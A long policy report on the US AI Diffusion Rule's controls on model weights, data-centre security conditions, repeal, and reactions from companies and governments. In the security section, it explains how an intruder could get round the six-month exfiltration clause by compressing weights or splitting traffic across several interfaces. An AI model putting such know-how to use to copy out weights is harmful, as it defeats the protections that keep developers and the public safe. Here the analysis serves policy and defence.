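BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any destination in the world, or to transfer them within a country, and cited regional stability as the reason. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) notes an additional anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside Tier 1. An Indian bank and a Chinese arms maker therefore faced the same presumption, although the chip rules treated them very differently.

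Companies from Tier 1 could usually avoid the application by using the exception for Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It was the only licence exception available for weights, and its conditions were looser for weights than for chips. A chip buyer had to be in a Tier 1 country and have its ultimate parent in one. A recipient of weights could be anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided its ultimate parent was headquartered in a Tier 1 country and it stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The recipient also didn't have to sign the certification that BIS required of chip buyers, and the exporter had no certificate to file. BIS could therefore have known less about where lawful copies of a model were than about where large clusters of chips were.

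The rule was strict about where a company was headquartered but loose about where it stored its models. This let American developers store models near their foreign customers, while excluding foreign competitors and foreign customers who wanted their own copies.

The licence requirement could also apply to a developer's own foreign staff, because US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Without an exemption, a laboratory in San Francisco would have needed a licence before a Brazilian engineer could work on its newest model. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in Tier 1, whatever the employee's nationality. The exemption did not cover visiting researchers from Tier 2 universities.

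### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the requirement to foreign models with a foreign direct product rule for weights. It treated a data centre as a plant, the chips and servers in it as major components, and the trained weights as the product. If a foreign data centre contained a listed type of chip that was subject to US export law, any model trained there that met the 4E091 size threshold was subject to it too. Most of the rule's reach came from the worldwide rule for chips, which covered chips made abroad with American technology. A French developer's model might therefore come under US law because a Taiwanese chip in the French data centre where it was trained had been designed with an American tool.

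Later changes to a model didn't remove it from US jurisdiction. A note in AGORA's copy of the regulation extends the rule to foreign weights after they are fine-tuned or quantized (stored with less numerical precision so that the model runs on smaller machines). Otherwise a developer could have finished a model on older, uncontrolled chips and argued that those chips had produced the final version.

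The effect on a foreign developer again depended on where it was headquartered. The French company could have sent its weights to other Tier 1 companies under the exception, but it would have needed a US licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank. An Emirati company that trained such a model at home could have kept using it there, but it would have needed a US licence to send a copy to its own office in Kenya. BIS would have reviewed both licence applications with a presumption of denial.

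### The warning to cloud providers

A foreign company can also rent an American data centre, train a model there and then download the weights. The chips never leave the United States, so no chip export needs a licence. BIS dealt with this case in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists red flags that companies should look into before going ahead.

The new red flag 28 concerned providers of rented computing that helped train a controlled model for a customer whose parent company had its headquarters outside Tier 1. BIS thought such work created a substantial risk that the weights would be exported without a licence, and that the provider would then have aided and abetted a violation. The provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider could apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one first.

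In the preamble, BIS gave the example of a cloud company training a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign corporation. The red flag itself is broader and applies wherever the customer or the provider operates. The National Law Review said this could be a vast expansion of export law, which would now affect training services that one company in the United States sold to another. BIS did not forbid the service, however. A customer who replied that the weights would stay in Virginia could go ahead, so the check depended on the customer's honesty and the provider's willingness to question the answer.

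### What BIS left open

BIS aimed the control at copies of the weights, and several ways to use or spread a strong model without a licensed copy remained.

The most important was access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. BIS wanted customers everywhere to benefit from the strongest models in this way. The developer can also monitor use, refuse dangerous requests and cut a customer off, which it cannot do once the customer has the weights.

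Running a model, known as inference, was also allowed on rented chips. The renting promise from Tier 1 chip buyers and the red flag for cloud providers both applied only to training controlled models. A company that had a lawful model, such as an open-weight one, could rent as many chips to run it as it could afford.

The rule allowed fine-tuning of a published model up to the limit described above. BIS called this a relatively small amount of extra training, but 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations is a quarter of the basic threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, that much training would take a Tier 2 country's standard allowance of H100s about 18 days.

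Finally, a developer could publish its weights without a licence, whatever the size of the model. An American company would have needed a licence to sell one copy of its best model to a Swiss bank, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial, but the company could have posted the same weights on a public website for anyone to download, including users in China. This follows from the principle that published technology is outside export law. In practice, the leading developers had a strong commercial reason not to publish their best models, and BIS was relying on it.

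### One model and three requests

If an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and matching the best published model would take fewer operations, 4E091 covers the closed model's weights.

A German engineering firm with no foreign parent wants its own copy of the weights to run on its servers in Stuttgart. Sending the weights is an export that requires a licence, but the exception applies, so the developer files no application and the firm uses up no quota. The firm must still store the weights in a facility that meets the security standards, because BIS applied that condition to the exception as a whole. If an Indian group owned the firm, the exception would not apply, and BIS would presume denial even though the weights were going to Stuttgart.

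Next, an American cloud company wants to keep a copy of the weights in its data centre in Mumbai. The same exception covers this copy, on the same storage condition, because the company's parent has its headquarters in Tier 1 and India is not under an arms embargo. The company can then sell Indian customers access to even the strongest American model from that data centre, but they can't get a copy of the weights.

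If an insurance company in Mumbai used an American developer's closed model through an API but wanted the weights instead, perhaps to keep its clients' data from the developer, the developer had to apply for a licence, and BIS presumed denial. Meeting the security standards or offering to keep the copy in Frankfurt would not have improved the insurer's chances. The chip rules gave Indian companies several channels, including a low-volume exception, but the weight rules had no equivalent. The insurer could still use the API, download the best published model and fine-tune it, or train its own model on whatever chips it could get.

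American developers could still serve customers in Mumbai from data centres there, which probably removed much of the commercial harm to them. This did less for foreign governments and companies that objected to depending on an American supplier, and which had the most reason to want a copy of the weights.

### Thieves and lawful holders

The licence requirement restricted only people willing to comply with it, so it would not stop a hacker from copying a model from a developer's servers. It also did not require developers who kept their weights inside the United States to guard them any better, because it applied only when weights left the country or reached a foreign national.

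This objection is serious because theft was central to the government's own case. BIS listed three kinds of people who could exploit a closed model's capabilities: its developer, those who negotiate with the developer or with companies that deploy the model, and those who have stolen the weights. It also judged that developers held their most advanced weights closely. If developers were already refusing to hand out copies, the government would have had few exports to refuse, and theft would have been the remaining danger.

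The government's case is based on what can happen after a lawful transfer. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation obtaining the weights and gaining permanent access to everything the model can do. Anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in to stop their products helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. A single leak would be very hard to contain. BIS therefore decided to examine every application closely, whoever the applicant was, and thought a presumption of denial would ensure this.

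Limiting lawful transfers could have made theft harder indirectly, because each additional holder is another organisation that a thief can attack or bribe, and whose own government might demand the file. The storage standards addressed how well the permitted holders protected it. Weights could also be diverted without theft. A front company could try to buy them, or pay for a training run, much as foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had bought chips. A licence requirement applies to that transaction because the seller is honest.

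The licence requirement made most sense against buyers who used deception and against careless holders of the weights. It would have done little to stop an intelligence service from breaking into the developer's own network, where the most valuable copies were. The chip controls offered some protection against such theft, since a thief needs advanced chips to run a large model for many users, though far fewer than to train one.

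### The moving threshold at the end of 2026

BIS dropped the rule before it had to calculate the moving threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 regulation removed 4E091 from the control list. The summary of that regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes new restrictions on chips and on remote access to them, but no replacement for the control on weights.

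At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. If 4E091 had survived and worked as BIS intended, it would have covered only closed models stronger than the best Chinese open one, which are the newest products of a few leading developers. The control on each model would have ended some months later, when an open model caught up.

The actual wording might have produced a different result. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips and good reason to use less computing power. If they had published efficient enough methods, matching their best model might take fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would then have stayed at 10²⁶, and some closed models would have needed a licence even though anyone could download a better one from China. If matching the Chinese model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the last row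 of the table, many closed models could have been exported anywhere without a licence. Officials would have had to estimate this number for a model whose developer had no duty to tell them how it was trained. Distillation would have complicated the estimate further, because the counting rule added the operations used to train a closed teacher model to its pupil's total.

A company in a country that could not lawfully receive closed American weights could have raised the threshold each time it published a stronger model, reducing the number of American models that needed a licence. The US government could have restricted publication by its own companies if it had changed its policy on open weights. It claimed jurisdiction over Chinese models trained on US-controlled chips, but it had little chance of enforcing that claim in China and could not recall files that people had already downloaded.

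The control is pointless for any task that an open model does well enough, and BIS accepted this when it wrote the exclusion. The case for the control depends on abilities that appear in closed models first. A lead of some months is enough for part of the safety work that BIS hoped for, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in important software, if people use the time.

But the delay was shorter than the one BIS had planned for chips. BIS set the limits for national validated end users to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need. The best open model at the end of 2026 is less than 12 months behind the frontier, and anyone can download it.

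The delay also does not depend mainly on a licence requirement. The strongest American models are still closed without one, because their developers make money by selling access and would lose it by giving the weights away. A licence requirement would have mattered if a developer had wanted to sell copies to foreign governments or large companies outside Tier 1. Developers have less commercial reason to refuse such a sale, since the buyer might pay a great deal and promise to keep the weights secret.

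## The security conditions for data centres and stored weights

The rule's controls on chips and on model weights took their security conditions from the same annex, Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations. Its 19 numbered paragraphs set out what a data centre operator had to accept to get validated end user status. A company that received controlled weights abroad under the exception for Tier 1 companies had to store them in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, even if the facility's operator was not seeking that status.

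The diffusion rule set much more demanding criteria for validated end user status than the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* had in October 2024. Gibson Dunn remarked that the criteria ran to more than two pages of the Federal Register, in smaller type than usual.

### Owners, partners and suppliers

An applicant had to show that it, its parents and its subsidiaries had no ties, such as research agreements, to the armed forces or military intelligence bodies that US export law singles out. It could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, or on equipment that the US telecoms regulator lists as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. Even if it had no American owners, it also had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies. An Emirati operator,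 for example, would have had to apply those rules to its own investments in China. G42 had accepted similar terms after months of private negotiations.

Under paragraph 13, which dealt with ownership, BIS would check the applicant for Chinese or other Tier 3 influence, using the test that the US government applies to contractors who handle classified information. It would also look at the applicant's finances, its senior managers, and any record of passing on technology without permission.

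The operator had to report shares or debt held by Tier 3 investors. If its shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange, it could ignore holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is 0.0001 percent. Microsoft would have had to track very small holdings by Chinese investors in shares that trade daily.

### Chips in transit and in use

The operator and the chip supplier had to agree a security plan for each shipment, with vetted carriers, anti-tampering measures, a record of who held the goods at each stage, and an inspection on arrival. The operator had to report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. Under paragraph 17 it also had to show how it would dispose of old chips, since someone else can still use a discarded chip to train models.

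Twice a year, the operator had to report to BIS on its chips and those of its parents and subsidiaries, including chips it had lost, broken or resold. In AGORA's copy of the regulation, the clause on installed chips covers all data centres "except" those in Tier 3 and in countries outside Tier 1. Taken literally, that leaves out Tier 2, where the risk of diversion was supposed to be greatest. This was probably a drafting error, because the next clause requires operators to report total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, and a separate half-yearly report listed the chips each approved operator had received.

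BIS could check these figures. Operators had to keep records for five years and admit officials for on-site reviews. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, and the rule suggested measuring how long the chips took to answer a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds, counting travel both ways, can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, but the test cannot identify who is using the chip.

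### Guards, assessors and staff

Under the basic standard in paragraph 14, the data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the scheme through which US agencies approve cloud services for sensitive but unclassified data. BIS added nine further controls from the government catalogue that FedRAMP uses, including break-in tests of the building. The operator had to treat weights as information whose loss would do severe harm and protect its secret training techniques equally well.

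An outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP programme and to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High. Meeting this requirement would have been easier for the large American cloud companies, which already sold services to US agencies at that level, than for a first-time applicant in Kenya.

Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. BIS also borrowed three sections of the Defense Department's building criteria for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The operator had to plan for an attempt to seize its chips, which in some countries could come from the host government.

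Under paragraph 18, the operator had to vet its staff and run a programme to detect insider threats. It could not give jobs with unescorted access to the building to anyone who was on a US sanctions list or had worked for a Tier 3 government, army or intelligence service. Nationality alone was not a ground for exclusion. Former employees of Tier 3 companies needed additional vetting, so an engineer who had worked at ByteDance could be hired after questions about remaining ties.

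These specific exclusions applied to people with unescorted access to the building. For people with remote access to its systems, the rule required the operator to have a vetting plan but let it decide what the plan would test. That is a weakness, because someone who wants to steal model weights rather than chips has little reason to enter the server room.

### The six-month clause

Paragraph 15, on cybersecurity, mostly referred to existing advice from US security agencies, but it also contained the rule's most original protection for weights. Operators had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used. For every "interface" that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, they also had to work out how much data it needed to pass for its proper purpose and prevent it from passing more.

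Another clause set a stricter condition for interfaces fast enough for someone to extract the weights through them in six months or less. These interfaces could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API, such as one that answers questions or fine-tunes the model.

The clause works because weights are large. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring that much data in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, requires about 127 kilobytes a second, roughly one megabit a second. Any interface at least that fast would have come under the clause.

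| Model | Size of the weights | Speed that would leak them in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 16 bits | 0.2 terabytes | 13 kilobytes a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 32 kilobytes a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes a second |
| 5 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 10 terabytes | 634 kilobytes a second |

An engineer typing commands into a remote terminal needs far less than 127 kilobytes a second, but an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer the 2 terabytes out in under two days. The clause would have forced operators to slow down or remove such general-purpose connections.

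It would also have covered almost every commercial service. A token is about four bytes of English text, so 127 kilobytes a second is around 32,000 tokens, enough for about 630 customers each receiving 50 tokens a second. Any popular model produces much more than that. The operator could still serve those customers, since the clause gives answering questions as an example of a narrow API, but it had to secure the API against attempts to extract the model through it. The distinction is sensible because an API that returns only answers cannot output the weight file, however fast it runs, unless someone has tampered with the machines behind it.

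The threshold has two weaknesses. First, the clause did not specify what numerical precision to assume when calculating the weights' size. An operator that assumed 16 bits per weight could leave a general-purpose connection running at just under 127 kilobytes a second. An intruder who compressed the weights to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, could then copy them out in about 46 days. Second, the clause tested each interface separately. Ten connections at 120 kilobytes a second would each pass, but an intruder using all ten could extract the uncompressed weights in 19 days. The general duty to limit every interface to what it needed would have helped with both problems, but it depended on the operator's judgement of what was needed.

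### The deadline of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months longer than for most of the rule. Gibson Dunn interpreted the staggered dates as an admission that the rule required a lot of work. Companies could apparently have sent weights abroad under the exception during those eight months without having to meet the storage standards.

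Weights stored under the exception would also have had less supervision than chips held by an approved operator. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the exporter had to make sure that the facility met the requirements in the three paragraphs before sending anything. The exception did not include the supplement's other paragraphs, so a German engineering firm with its own copy of a model would have needed the yearly outside assessment but would not have had to send BIS half-yearly reports or pass the ownership test.

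Long before the January deadline, the Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce the rule. But it did not change the text, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the federal regulations, still contained the conditions in August 2026. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The November 2026 regulation ended the uncertainty. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the whole framework for data centre validated end users among the parts the regulation deleted.

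### What the conditions would have stopped

The conditions would probably have worked well against carelessness and ordinary crime. A thief with an employee's password would have had only a slow, monitored connection, and one who wanted the chips would have had to get past guards and inventory checks. Operators had a strong reason to comply because they could have lost validated end user status, possibly in every country at once. Revocation would have stopped new deliveries but not removed chips already installed.

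The security conditions would have done less against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an employee who has never worked for a Tier 3 government or use a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. FedRAMP High was designed for unclassified data, and the US government keeps classified data on separate, more heavily protected systems.

The conditions can be compared with the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional but opportunistic hackers, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth the routine operations of leading state intelligence services, and the fifth those services' highest-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the most capable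 attackers would take years of further investment.

Supplement No. 10 seems closest to the third level. It includes insider-threat programmes, dedicated storage and control over outgoing data, but little in it would stop a well-funded state. An operator could perhaps have adopted stricter practices, which FedRAMP High and the agencies' advice leave room for, but the rule did not require it to.

At least one leading developer was working on similar measures. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard that it calls ASL-3. It limited the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights, for the same reason that BIS had. It also required two people to approve access to the weights, a requirement that Supplement No. 10 does not mention. But under Anthropic's policy the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company,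 and the rule's conditions had much the same limit. BIS would have added an accredited outside assessor and the power to penalise failure.

### The developers' own data centres

Neither the licence requirement nor the exception's storage condition applied to a developer that kept its weights in the United States. An American data centre also does not need validated end user status to receive chips, because deliveries to it are not exports.

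The text is less clear about American companies that did have the status. Paragraph 14 refers to the operator's data centres without saying where. Paragraph 8 allowed approved operators to store controlled weights in Tier 1 countries, or in other permitted countries at sites that Tier 1 companies owned or operated. It ended by requiring compliance with the three security paragraphs. That requirement could be read as covering only the sites outside Tier 1, or all of them. On the second reading, Microsoft or Google would have had to meet the standard wherever it stored a controlled model, including in Virginia. The first reading, which leaves out American sites, fits better with a status that exists to permit exports.

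A developer's own systems are probably the most likely target for theft. A new model is there months before any foreign customer could have a copy, and so are the researchers, code and unfinished versions that an intelligence service would also want. Guarding foreign copies reduces the risk that exports add, but not the risk at home.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a developer keeps a model at one American site and three foreign sites, and that thefts at the sites are independent of one another. Suppose also that each foreign site has a 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year without the security conditions, and a 1 percent chance with them.

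| Yearly risk at the American site | Risk with no foreign copies | With three unprotected foreign copies | With three protected foreign copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 18.5 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 31.4 percent | 22.4 percent |

In both rows the conditions remove most of the extra risk from exporting the model. This is a large improvement if the American site is well protected. If it is poorly protected, the chance of theft stays above 20 percent regardless of security abroad, and a thief who can choose between the sites will go to the American one.

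BIS could answer that its powers concern exports and that domestic security was a matter for other laws. That is a good answer for a developer that exports nothing, but a weaker one for companies that wanted universal validated end user status. In return for that status, BIS already regulated what companies did at home, requiring American ones to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. It could also have asked them to protect weights stored in the United States to the same standard as weights stored abroad.

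The six-month clause would have been a greater burden in the United States than abroad. A foreign site that mainly handles customers' queries can operate through a narrow API. Researchers who are still developing a model need to open, copy and change its weights every day, and the clause would have slowed each of these tasks or required new tools for it. A developer that rented its computing could have avoided the condition, because validated end user status belonged to the companies that owned and operated the chips.

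## Objections to the rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

BIS took comments on the rule from 13 January to 15 May 2025, after it had become law but before companies had to follow it. Most of the companies and governments that spoke up wanted BIS to loosen or drop it. A smaller group, including the AI developer Anthropic, wanted it stricter. Nearly all had a commercial or diplomatic interest in the outcome, and that interest often predicts which parts of the rule they wanted to keep.

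### Published a week before the handover

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule with a request for comments, which means the regulation takes effect before the agency collects public comments. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, called the rule "misguided" the same day and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, said the administration was rushing out a major change days before a presidential transition and without meaningful input from industry. Trade associations made the same complaint in a letter to President Biden published by NFTC (2025), a US business group.

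Parts of the plan leaked before the rule came out. CCIA (2025), an association of computer and internet companies, had joined four others in writing to the administration in December about what they had heard. On 5 January, Ken Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked a draft in detail in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all lobbied against the rule before its release, according to *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025). So the largest companies had some chance to make their case, though they were responding to leaked drafts.

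The procedure was lawful because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export regulations from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. BIS had made its 2022 and 2023 chip controls in much the same way. Advance notice can also let buyers in China stock up before a control begins. According to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US government restricted those sales in April 2025. But BIS gave up much of the advantage of skipping notice by giving companies four months to comply. Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were stockpiling ahead of the May deadline.

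The stockpiling argument also does not explain why the rule appeared in the administration's last week. Glueck wrote that the draft gave companies only 60 days, which would have made the rule binding in mid-March. The published version gave them 120, which left the decision whether to enforce it entirely to the Trump administration, which had not written it. Dangor reports that Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, asked congressional leaders to overturn the rule if the Trump administration did not.

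### The argument that quotas would help China

The companies mainly argued that limits on friendly countries would create customers for Chinese suppliers. In a late February blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI*, Microsoft called the rule a gift to China's AI sector and compared the danger with the spread of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier. It said customers in Tier 2 countries already worried that they would be unable to buy the computing capacity they would need later.

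Oracle's Glueck gave a higher estimate of the loss, writing in January that the draft would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. That figure is hard to believe. Heim had estimated that more than 75 percent of AI computing power was in Tier 1 countries, so even a total ban on sales to all other countries would have closed off less than a quarter of the market as it then stood, and the published rule fell far short of a total ban.

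Defenders of the rule replied that customers had nowhere else to buy AI chips. The Biden administration believed that China could not export them in large numbers. Anthropic wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910C did about 1.04 trillion operations a second for each watt of power, against 2.08 for Nvidia's GB200, and that only about 20 percent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. Even in Switzerland, which the rule left out of its top tier, the international broadcaster Swissinfo wrote that no other country came close to the United States in producing the latest generation of chips.

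Glueck replied in a second post, *America Last?* (2025), that buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that money from countries shut out by the quotas would pay for Chinese factories that Beijing would otherwise have to subsidise. The figures for Huawei's chips in early 2025 do not refute this argument, because it is about the long run. It depends on how fast Chinese output could grow, which is relevant to what countries outside Tier 1 bought after the withdrawal.

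Harithas thought the danger was a slow drift away from American control rather than an open break. He also noticed that the rule accidentally gave Tier 2 countries a reason to favour open models, because the US claimed control over weights trained on American chips unless the developer published them. China was already presenting itself as the patron of open models.

Both sides cited R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Glueck took it as a warning that customers without American technology would turn to DeepSeek's models running on Chinese clouds. Anthropic saw it as support for export controls. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US controlled them, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the embargo on high-end chips was his main constraint. Both can be right, since R1 showed what a Chinese developer could do with American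 chips but provided little evidence about whether Huawei could supply Brazil.

### The argument that the scheme was too complex

Glueck listed eight new acronyms in the draft. Nvidia complained that the rule was more than 200 pages long. Glueck counted 168 pages in the final version, and Microsoft counted 41 in the Federal Register, which uses small type. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the chip makers' association asked BIS in April to "rethink" the rule, arguing that such complicated and far-reaching controls would damage American competitiveness.

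Some of the specific criticisms were good. Glueck pointed out that one of the controls in FedRAMP High requires a data centre to be on US territory or under US jurisdiction, and concluded that no foreign data centre met the standard. BIS almost certainly did not mean to enforce that control in a scheme for approving foreign sites, but a company about to spend a lot of money on compliance had reason to ask.

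He also objected to setting the limits for universal validated end users as percentages, because a company could place more chips in Malaysia by installing more in the United States. If a certain number of chips in Malaysia is dangerous, he argued, it is dangerous however many the company owns at home. This objection applies to the limits as a safeguard against diversion, but not to their other purpose of keeping most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries, since a percentage measures that directly.

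He also wrote, mistakenly, that the rule in effect shrank 143 countries to about three and a half, which he got by dividing the 25 percent allowed in all Tier 2 countries combined by the 7 percent allowed in any one of them. That is only the smallest number of countries in which a company could use its whole allowance. A company could also have put one percent of its chips in each of 25 countries.

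Microsoft also wanted a simpler rule. It proposed dropping the quotas and the second tier but keeping the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers use AI. This would have removed a fairly simple part of the rule, since the quotas for a company like Microsoft came to three percentages, and kept the long security annex, which favoured the big American cloud companies. Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and it had data centres in most of the Tier 2 countries that it named as American friends.

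The other companies that objected also had clear commercial interests. Nvidia made more money abroad than in the United States, Dangor notes, and 17 percent of its revenue came from China. Nvidia's claim that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs was misleading, since BIS had exempted gaming cards for buyers outside Tier 3. Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit.

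### Poland, Switzerland and the other friends

Governments objected more to having a quota than to its size. Poland is the clearest case. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025), Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, said the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, which is fewer than 5,000 H100s. He did not expect the limit to slow Polish AI that year or the next.

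Poland objected strongly to the rule. In the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision incomprehensible and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. His ministry said it had not been consulted. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes President Andrzej Duda's complaint that Poland had been placed in a group of countries that the United States did not consider its most trusted friends. The founder of a Polish AI company suggested the decision might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. The article notes that Washington was selling Poland F-35 fighters, which suggests that it trusted Poland with technology at least as sensitive as graphics processors.

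*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), argues that the limit of 50,000 advanced processors would not be enough in the long run for private companies to build leading models, so Poland might have to import such models. In early 2025 the limit was still high enough, since a single cluster of that size could have trained a controlled model in about 70 days. But the limit was fixed while the leading developers' clusters were growing, so the institute was right that it would become less adequate over time.

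The US government argued that the tiers reflected risk, and that a country could face a limit without having done anything wrong. BIS saw some danger of theft or diversion even where the buyer's government was friendly and careful. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, added that the administration also wanted the rest of the world to get the hardware it needed for AI applications. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* that the policy took into account allies' desire to share in the benefits.

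That defence works only if governments can read the criteria and try to meet them, and BIS published none for the top tier. In a Reuters story carried by the radio site Froggyweb, Standerski said the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for Poland's place. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, complained in Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland* that the classification was not transparent. Glueck pointed out that the leaked draft had 20 favoured countries and the final rule had 18, dropping Switzerland and Poland. Denmark and Finland stayed in, as did French Guiana as part of France, while Israel ended up in the same group as Yemen.

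Both governments turned to private diplomacy. The Polish foreign ministry got the United States to promise consultations, and Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February. By March, Standerski saw "a big chance" that Poland would move up to Tier 1. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* reported that Parmelin had opened talks with Washington to have the decision overturned, and Swissinfo also reported that Switzerland had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms.

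Malaysia and India had the most to lose in practice, because they were planning data centres that would have needed many times the standard chip limit. Microsoft listed India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the friendly countries that the rule had relegated to the middle tier. China, which was already under embargo, also objected on behalf of this tier. Its foreign ministry said the rule's fundamental aim was to deprive developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

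### A line through the single market

The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued the day BIS released the rule, said that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's own interest. Virkkunen and Šefčovič had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to dealing with the next one.

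The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February, lists the 17 EU members in Tier 2: all 13 countries that had joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Members of the parliament argued that the tiers would disrupt the single market and endanger the EU's common approach to AI. They raised the issue with the Commission but did not vote on a resolution. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the technology industry, added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

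The EU's single market lets goods and companies move between member states as if within one country. Under the rule, a German company could have ordered any number of chips for a site in Munich, but the headquarters test would have limited a Czech company at the same site to the channels open to Tier 2. If the German company had sold its chips to a buyer in Prague, US law would have treated the sale as a reexport. The rule would also have given a cloud company choosing between Leipzig and Wrocław a reason to choose Leipzig.

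Judging EU members one by one has some merit. They share a law on sensitive exports, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the controls, and some do it better than others. However, chips could reach a member state whose controls Washington distrusted from a trusted neighbour without a customs check, and the rule relied on the first buyer's promise to prevent this. Treating the EU as one unit, in either tier, would have been easier to police. Washington could hardly have chosen Tier 2, because the Netherlands and Germany both hold important parts of the chip supply chain.

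### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic sent its comment on 29 April, after opponents had been attacking the rule for three months. It asked the administration to keep and strengthen the framework, without pausing it to make changes, arguing that any delay would give Chinese buyers more time to smuggle and stockpile chips.

Anthropic also argued that cheap power and foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad, and that within three to five years the United States might depend on them for its own computing. Harithas had described the same pull towards places with cheap power, which might not stay aligned with the United States or out of China's reach. Anthropic added that power equipment and chips were too scarce in the near term to build both at home and abroad, so limiting foreign construction would steer chips to the United States.

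The other part was about China. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic cited, American developers had multiplied the computing used to train their models by about five each year since late 2021, and Chinese developers by about three. If both rates held for three years, the gap would widen more than fourfold. This is evidence for the older controls on sales to China, in force since 2022, but it has little bearing on whether Poland or Malaysia needed a quota.

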